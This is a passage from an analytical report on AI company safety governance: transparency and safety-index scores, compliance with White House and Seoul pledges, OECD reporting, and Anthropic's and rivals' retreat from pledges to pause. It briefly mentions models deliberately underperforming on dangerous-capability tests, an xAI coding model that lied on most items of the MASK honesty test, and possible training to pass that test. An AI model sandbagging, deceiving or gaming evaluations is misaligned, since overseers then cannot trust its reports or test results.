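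Lawsuits also discourage disclosure. Developers facing copyright claims have reason to keep quiet about their training data, and publishing an unfavourable safety test might help someone sue. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

Neither reason fully explains the pattern, because IBM and Writer disclosed everything the index asks about computing power. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before building on it. Competition may also matter less to them, since the developers of the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM's score also rose partly because of how it presented its answers. The researchers supplied sample answers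 for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, an index can move a very secretive company towards the average but have little effect on companies that are already there.

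The index had some effect on particular disclosures in 2025. When Wang and colleagues checked companies' pledges to the White House, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they did this, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. Readers still cannot tell whether any company's security improved.

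### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collect public documents, test results and news reports, and send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026.

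Seven outside experts then grade the companies. Each expert grades only the domains in their field, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to tests for biological weapons. An A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0. The grade for a domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain grades.

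The table shows overall grades in all four editions, with scores for the last two.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
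| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The three leaders improved over the first three editions and then stopped improving. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of seven of the eight companies in both editions fell, and only Meta's rose. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

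Small changes in these scores mean very little. If one of five reviewers gives a domain a C instead of a B, the company's overall score falls by about 0.03. OpenAI's score has fallen by that much since December, and Anthropic's has fallen by less.

Larger changes are also hard to interpret because two of December's eight reviewers left, a new one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. But some grades fell even where the indicators stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+ on risk assessment, although reviewers still praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests. The companies may have become less careful, the panel may have become stricter, or reviewers may have expected more because the models had become more dangerous. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers who served both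 times changed their marks.

A company's grade can also rise while one of its commitments gets weaker. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although a reviewer in the same edition criticised the company for retreating from its pledge to pause development. The panel judged its framework the most detailed and credited it with arrangements for outside review. Those may be real improvements, but the grade alone doesn't show that the pledge was weakened.

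### Who answers the survey

More of the large companies now answer the index's survey, which is the clearest sign that they pay attention to the index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which commended both for the increase in transparency. That edition advised Meta to do the same, and Meta did so for the next one. OpenAI and Z.ai answered both surveys, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud answered neither, and Mistral did not answer in its first year in the index.

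xAI had answered in December but failed to respond in 2026. Its overall score then fell by 0.52, which might look like a penalty for silence. But DeepSeek, which had not answered in either edition, fell by 0.55. xAI had other problems too, since reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. The institute also carried over some of xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing, which softened the effect of not replying.

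Completing the survey takes little effort and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Meta's decision to take part therefore shows that it cared about the index at least a little, but is much weaker evidence that the company became more careful.

### Whistleblowing policies as a test case

A better sign of influence would be a company adopting a practice after the institute recommended it in the index. In July the institute repeated most of its December recommendations in similar words. It again told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to set measurable thresholds in their safety frameworks, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy. Meta made more progress. It had been advised to broaden its risk assessments, and by July it had run more internal and outside tests. But reviewers noted that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership,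 so the recommendation may have had little to do with the additional testing.

Nearly half of the survey is about whistleblowing, so that is a good place to look for the index's influence. In a whistleblowing policy, a company explains how employees can report a danger and promises to protect them if they do. If the company publishes the policy, outsiders can check it for gaps, such as a confidentiality agreement that overrides the protection.

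By July 2026, two of the nine companies had published a full policy. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024, before the first edition of the index, so the index cannot have caused the release. The release followed public disputes over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company.

Anthropic is the stronger case. When it answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, it shared details of its policy and promised to release a public version soon. It had done so by the next edition. The timing suggests the survey may have helped, if only because someone at Anthropic had to write an answer the public would see.

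Another possible cause is a new California law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. It forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. The provisions the institute cites would explain why Anthropic needed a policy, but they do not require the company to publish it. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, however, lists publishing such a policy as an example of good practice.

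Google, Meta and xAI faced the same California law and appeared in the same index, yet none of them has published a full policy. So the law and the index together were not enough to make a company publish. Anthropic may have been more willing to publish because it wants a reputation for safety, though the index could still have affected when it did so.

Whether a company publishes its policy is also a poor guide to how good the policy is. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using survey answers as well as public documents. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company got above 1.0. Google had no public policy but scored about as well as the two companies that did, because it had described its policy in the survey.

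Even the leaders offered almost no evidence that their systems for handling employees' concerns work. No company published figures on how many concerns employees had raised or what happened to them, although large companies in other industries, such as Siemens and Volkswagen, do. A company can also have a reasonable policy and still behave unreasonably. While Meta was improving its grade, it was enforcing an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies.

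So the best example of the index's influence is one published document. The document is useful to Anthropic's employees, who can now publicly hold the company to its wording, but outsiders can't tell whether the employees have become more willing to report a danger.

### Criticisms of the scorecards

A company may get a low grade on the AI Safety Index because it disclosed little rather than because its practices are poor, and the same is true of a zero from Wang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling these two causes apart.

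Some of the institute's low scores may reflect a lack of published information. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy scored 0 for keeping employees informed within three months of a report, although SB 53 requires monthly updates. The institute gives a zero whenever it finds no information, so the policy may not have mentioned these updates. Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment because it had published so little, but a C- for current harms, a domain that relies heavily on outside tests of the models. Meta got a D- in that domain. Alibaba's models seem to be safer than one would expect from its disclosures.

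The institute can reply that it offers every company a survey in which it can easily describe good practices it hasn't published. It also says it chose indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences. This is a fair answer to wealthy American companies, but it is less convincing for Chinese developers, who work under binding rules and government standards and have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this, but each reviewer decides how much it should count.

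Conversely, companies may get credit for things that are not true. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards could outscore one that admits to gaps. Outside tests and news reports provide some protection, and they account for much of xAI's F on current harms, but they are little help with anything that happens inside a company. For example, the institute does not try to grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough.

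Critics can also object that the publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk and also chooses the indicators and the panel. In December 2025 it added an indicator for whether a company had endorsed the institute's own statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still run its laboratory carefully.

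In its defence, the institute leaves the grading to outside experts and publishes the evidence they receive, so sceptics can regrade the companies themselves. The disputed indicator is one of ten in its domain, and there are six domains, so it makes up about a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weigh indicators equally. The panel's views on existential risk also make little difference to the ranking. Dropping the existential safety domain and averaging the other five letter grades for July 2026 only makes Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. The level of the grades is more open to dispute, because reviewers who worry less about catastrophe might have given every company higher marks.

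Companies' scores depend heavily on the grading method. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, grades only companies' published safety frameworks, and it scores them against a long list of detailed criteria instead of asking experts for an overall impression. In its 2025 assessment, no company scored above 35%. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own safety frameworks domain, but its panel does the grading. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a seemingly much better C+ for their frameworks.

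SaferAI's approach makes it easier to see which part of a framework has changed between versions, and the score depends less on who the reviewers are. But SaferAI grades only the document, so a company can score well with a framework it does not follow.

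## Whether AI companies do what their voluntary pledges and guidance ask

The scorecards grade companies on criteria the graders chose, so a company with a low grade can reply that it never agreed to those criteria. It has less of an excuse when they come from a promise it signed. Many AI companies signed commitments to the White House in 2023 or at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and researchers have since checked compliance with both sets. Other schemes, such as the NIST framework and the G7's code of conduct, don't require a signature, but some companies report whether they follow them.

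### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered safety testing, security and public reporting, but nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

Wang and colleagues turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators, then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently made all 480 decisions and disagreed on 117, which the whole team then settled. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, since random answers would differ on about 240. Much of it came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying what would count.

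The average company satisfied about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
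| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% average is misleading because half of the companies had no models that produced images or sound, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The eight companies to which the commitment applied still averaged 84%. Cohere, a Canadian developer in the middle of the table, received full marks by default on all four indicators, and without them its overall score would be 35% instead of 43%.

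The public reporting results suggest that demand from customers gave all the companies a reason to advertise their models' abilities, but did not lead all of them to publish tests of the dangers. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Nvidia, for instance, published some safety results but none on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it got no point.

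### How the researchers scored the protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to protect weights they had not released. Wang and colleagues split this commitment into three indicators:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
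|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic |
| Give access only to staff who need it for their jobs | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The study also reports 23%, because Palantir gets full marks in its tables for not appearing to develop frontier models. Palantir's total would then be 14 points, half of them for promises that the researchers judged not to apply to it.

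The scores depended on exactly what a company had written. Anthropic missed the third indicator because its policy described tools for managing access but did not say that those tools controlled access to weights. Nvidia sells such security services but scored zero because it did not clearly say that it used them to protect its own models.

Nvidia very probably does restrict access to its unreleased models, since they are valuable, so its score of zero is better evidence that it didn't disclose its practices than that it was careless. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail could help an attacker. Some silence is harder to excuse, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators with a general description. For example, a company can say that it has a programme to detect insider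 threats without explaining how to evade it.

Companies also kept some practices outside security secret. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator, but got no point because it did not make clear which risks it had tested for.

### Whether the pledge changed anything

A high score shows that a company published evidence of a practice, but not that it adopted the practice because of the pledge. When Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to find extra evidence, they asked what each company had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before any company signed. A practice that began in February 2023 could therefore count towards a pledge made in July.

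The differences between signatories don't settle the matter either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. The White House had started with the leading developers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this group already worked in ways that fitted the commitments better.

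Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, while other companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes technical advice on keeping these promises, which may have helped its members. But its six members were also among the largest and best-known developers, and companies such as Amazon and OpenAI earned two of the 30 points for being members.

Companies earned some points for doing very little in practice. OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research by writing its safety framework, which is a policy document. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it.

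Measuring the pledge's effect would require scoring the same companies as they were in June 2023, as well as developers that never signed. Both groups would be hard to assess from old web pages. Companies could help by publishing what they changed after signing. Anthropic does part of this on a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments.

### The Berkeley tests

NIST's framework and the more detailed Berkeley profile are recommendations, so a developer that ignores them has not broken a promise. Barrett and colleagues tested how far GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 fulfilled the profile's nine minimum practices. Companies had already released all four models, so a high rating would mean that a developer had adopted the practice independently of the profile. The test could serve as a baseline for later comparison, but it could not show that the guidance had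 worked.

The nine practices also differ in how much an outsider can see. One is to tell outsiders about risks, for example in a system card that anyone can read. Another is to keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet. A developer could do this carefully for years in an internal document, and readers of its public papers wouldn't know. Barrett and colleagues offered the ratings mainly to illustrate what the guidance meant for real models.

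Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, came with a second test on newer models. Even a large improvement between the two tests would be difficult to attribute to the guidance, because the guidance had changed. Barrett and colleagues had added material on red-teaming, protecting model weights, and models that deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Developers had also begun to publish their own safety frameworks, partly because of the promises they made in Seoul.

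### How many companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were more demanding than the White House ones because they included a deadline and required companies to publish how they would meet the commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories promised to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

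Three of the original sixteen signatories had detailed policies when they signed. Soon after the deadline, the watchdog group the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta, Mistral and xAI, whose finished framework was late. The group gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

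Four more companies had joined by then, making twenty. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen companies and two from the later four. Of the other eight, six had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That same month IBM ranked first in the transparency index, although it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

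At least one signatory, Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026. New frameworks from the largest developers have become harder to count as voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires those developers to write, publish and follow one.

All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the commitments, which suggests that signing led companies to publish, though those already willing to publish may have been the ones willing to sign. In China, signing seems to have had no visible effect. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, had none by July 2026. Elsewhere, the rise from three frameworks to twelve in about 19 months is reasonable evidence that a specific promise with a public deadline can increase disclosure.

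It is weaker evidence of a change in practice. METR also recorded which elements each framework contained in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds based on a model's capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six companies had the last three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So only six of the twenty signatories had published a policy containing the central promise in a form METR recognised, though others might have set thresholds on some other basis.

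Even that count is out of date. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said that four of the six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index did not cover the other two. All four companies still had published frameworks, so counting frameworks would not have revealed the change.

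Many of the promises are also too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its commitments. According to the paper, low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

### Reporting to the OECD

In 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks and reporting publicly. According to Brookings, governments then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, to build a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code. The OECD launched a standard questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, which makes answers easier to compare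 than the documents companies design for themselves.

The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, that April (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, other firms such as Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu, and some research and educational institutions. The reports varied in length. Amazon's was 23 pages, Hitachi's was 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, was 10, according to an appendix in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

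After analysing these reports from 20 organisations, the OECD (2025) concluded in September 2025 that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial tests and AI tools that help to explain a model's behaviour. It also found that the organisations identified and evaluated risks in very different ways. The OECD saw signs of a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency, but 20 organisations are limited evidence for such a shift, especially as several already published system cards and safety frameworks.

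The analysis summarises what organisations said, so it cannot show how well they followed the code. Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, each organisation attests that its own information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The White House study gives some reason for caution about such accounts. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who found security flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it did not say whether the rewards covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

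The questionnaire may be more useful inside organisations than outside them. Participants told the OECD that completing it had helped them internally, and *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the benefits as better coordination and capacity-building. If one department has to ask another how it tests for a risk, they may discover that no one tests for it. That would be a change in practice without pressure from customers or the press, but the evidence for these internal benefits, too, is what participants said.

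A second round is under way. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, aimed partly at small and medium-sized businesses, and organisations can now submit reports at any time. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it. That is twice the number of first-round reports, but some companies may not follow through. Organisations are supposed to report at least once a year, so repeat reports from the original 25 would be more informative. They could show whether the answers had changed and which organisations had stopped reporting.

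### What organisations say about NIST and ISO guidance

Most organisations that use AI have never signed a pledge about it, and nobody grades them. For these, the main evidence is surveys. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes one of about 500 organisations, carried out between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share that said each of these had influenced their decisions about responsible AI:

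| Law or guidance | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 16% |
| None of these | 12% |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. About a third of respondents cited it, and about a third cited the NIST framework, which is substantial because both are voluntary. More respondents cited the two European laws. The previous year's survey did not offer either voluntary standard as an answer, so the results don't show whether their influence is growing.

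An organisation that rebuilt its testing around the NIST framework and one that borrowed a few headings for a policy document would both say that the framework "influenced" them. The answers about the executive order suggest that some respondents interpreted the question broadly. The share citing it rose from 19% to 21%, although the government had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Some may have meant a later order, or practices that they had adopted under the old one and kept.

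Another limit is that the sample included no organisations from China. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. They know more than most colleagues about which guidance their organisation uses, but they also have a reason to present their own work well.

Other answers in the same survey show a gap between having a policy and carrying it out. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, but the average organisation scored only 2.3 on McKinsey's four-level scale, where level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. Although 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, only 29% were actively addressing it.

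Self-reports are least reliable on whether the policies reduced harm. A quarter of respondents said their policies had led to fewer AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations with any incident stayed at 8%, and that among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The policies may have prevented incidents that wider use of AI would otherwise have caused, or organisations may have become better at noticing incidents. Respondents may also have judged their own policies too generously. Outside auditors could check some of these claims when organisations seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST framework has no equivalent certificate.

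## Episodes in which AI companies changed course under criticism

Scorecards and checks of pledges show what companies publish, but rarely why a company decided to publish or change something. The history of a single decision can sometimes show the reason, if the record includes who complained, when, and what the company was already planning to do.

### How one case can support a causal claim

Raji and Buolamwini could compare the face-classification companies they had named with others they had not. Most episodes in which a company gives way to critics allow no such comparison, because nobody knows what the company would have done without the criticism. Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, and often deal with it by process tracing, in which they work out what else should be true if the proposed cause were the real one, and then check. David Collier's *Understanding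 Process Tracing* (2011) describes several such checks. If an explanation fails a "hoop test", researchers can discard it, but passing proves little. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one does not rule it out.

Public pressure can explain a company's change of course only if the criticism came before the decision, but outsiders usually know only the date of the announcement. A response within days suggests a connection only if the company could have arranged it that quickly. A company's own explanation is weak evidence when it flatters the company, but stronger when it admits a mistake or drops a position the company was defending a week earlier. Public pressure is also a less convincing explanation if a law, a contract, an accident or a launch schedule would have produced the same change.

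A quick response is persuasive only if it would otherwise have been surprising. If $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{pressure} \mid E)}{P(\text{rival} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{pressure})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{pressure})}{P(E \mid \text{rival})}.$$

Suppose that a company changes a policy in the week after an exposé, and that pressure would produce a response that fast half the time. If the company might otherwise have made the change in any week of the year, the chance of its falling in that week was about 1 in 50, so the timing favours pressure as the explanation by 25 to 1. If a contract required the change within seven weeks, the chance was about 1 in 7, and the ratio drops to 3.5 to 1.

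### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May, Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and that it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork.

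Pressure is the best explanation for this reversal. It took six days, and Altman's admission was embarrassing enough to be credible. The main alternative explanation is legal risk, because US securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to regulators. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, but their complaint became public only in July. If OpenAI's lawyers were already worried in May, the publicity probably made them act that week.

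The change gave former employees a real freedom they had not had before, which they could verify from the letters OpenAI sent them. But OpenAI gave up very little. The change delayed no product, and the people with the grievance were former colleagues of employees OpenAI wanted to keep. It affected who could talk about OpenAI's safety work, but not how OpenAI did that work.

### Two documents that arrived late

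Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a system card. When TechCrunch reported the omission on 3 April, Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card once the model became generally available. It instead published a short card on 16 April, about two months before general availability, and a fuller report later that month. The earlier date suggests that the criticism sped up publication. Google had also told TechCrunch that it had already run its safety tests, so only its disclosure changed.

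The episode does not seem to have changed Google's habits for long. That September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were worried Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments in how it released new models. Then, on 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance.

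Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul commitments, asked Google for those evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the older evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had been using a new, unannounced model for seven days. If so, the delay had shrunk from 22 days to 7, but Google was still releasing models before documenting them.

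xAI was much later. Like the other Seoul signatories, it had promised a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher reports that this consisted largely of placeholders and that the fuller version did not appear until August. Critics had complained about the delay for months, so the order of events is right, but the long lag leaves room for other causes. At the end of July, xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code for AI developers, which requires a framework. That commitment explains the timing at least as well as the criticism does.

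xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may only have trained it to do a little better on that test, so the only clear result of the pressure was the framework itself.

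### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Some companies had made a much more demanding promise, to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe. Anthropic had called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

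Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Both also depend on what Anthropic can find out about its competitors. A single competitor that is close behind and discloses nothing could prevent either promise from taking effect.

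The old pledge also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, rather than strict ones it could relax, and will strengthen them if rivals are strict or far behind.

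Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it believes this partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But governments had done less than it hoped, and some of the safeguards it would eventually need may be impossible for one company to provide. Its tests had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

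Competition was the main reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. If one developer paused and others did not, Anthropic argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and competing.

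Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave another reason. A rule that stops development once a model reaches a danger threshold puts the company under great pressure to decide that the model has not reached it. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of this pressure. But if the pressure is as strong as he describes, a strict public pledge can make a company's disclosures less reliable, because an honest report of danger would oblige it to stop development.

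### The reaction, and what Anthropic restored

Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. Williams and Freund began with a negative view, arguing that breaking the pledge would have exposed a company to public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that pausing to honor it would have sent a convincing warning. In their view, a report that admits to high risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect.

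They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Being open about the change seemed better to them than either. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise preferred an open retreat to a silent one, but concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

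The case for candour is reasonable, but it applies to any promise that becomes hard to keep. If companies can withdraw a pledge with little penalty once it starts to matter, customers and investors have little reason to reward them for making it. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

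Anthropic revised the policy again 37 days later. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may consider pausing even when neither of its conditional promises applies. Anthropic called the changes "mostly clarificatory", and the new wording does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had not restored the old pledge by version 3.4, in July.

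Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, including the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025. It says the original policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more, through regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, but the company does not treat the goals as binding. It also promises less than before about what it will do if the risks are too high.

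### The same retreat at other companies

Other developers had already started to make their promises depend on what rivals did. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, listed pausing development or release as a possible response if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that the measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them.

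OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to stay more protective than that developer.

In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the critical threshold the company had set. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised four companies, including Meta, for weakening their pledges. The institute notes that some of the four cited competitors as a reason, but its summary does not give a separate reason for Meta.

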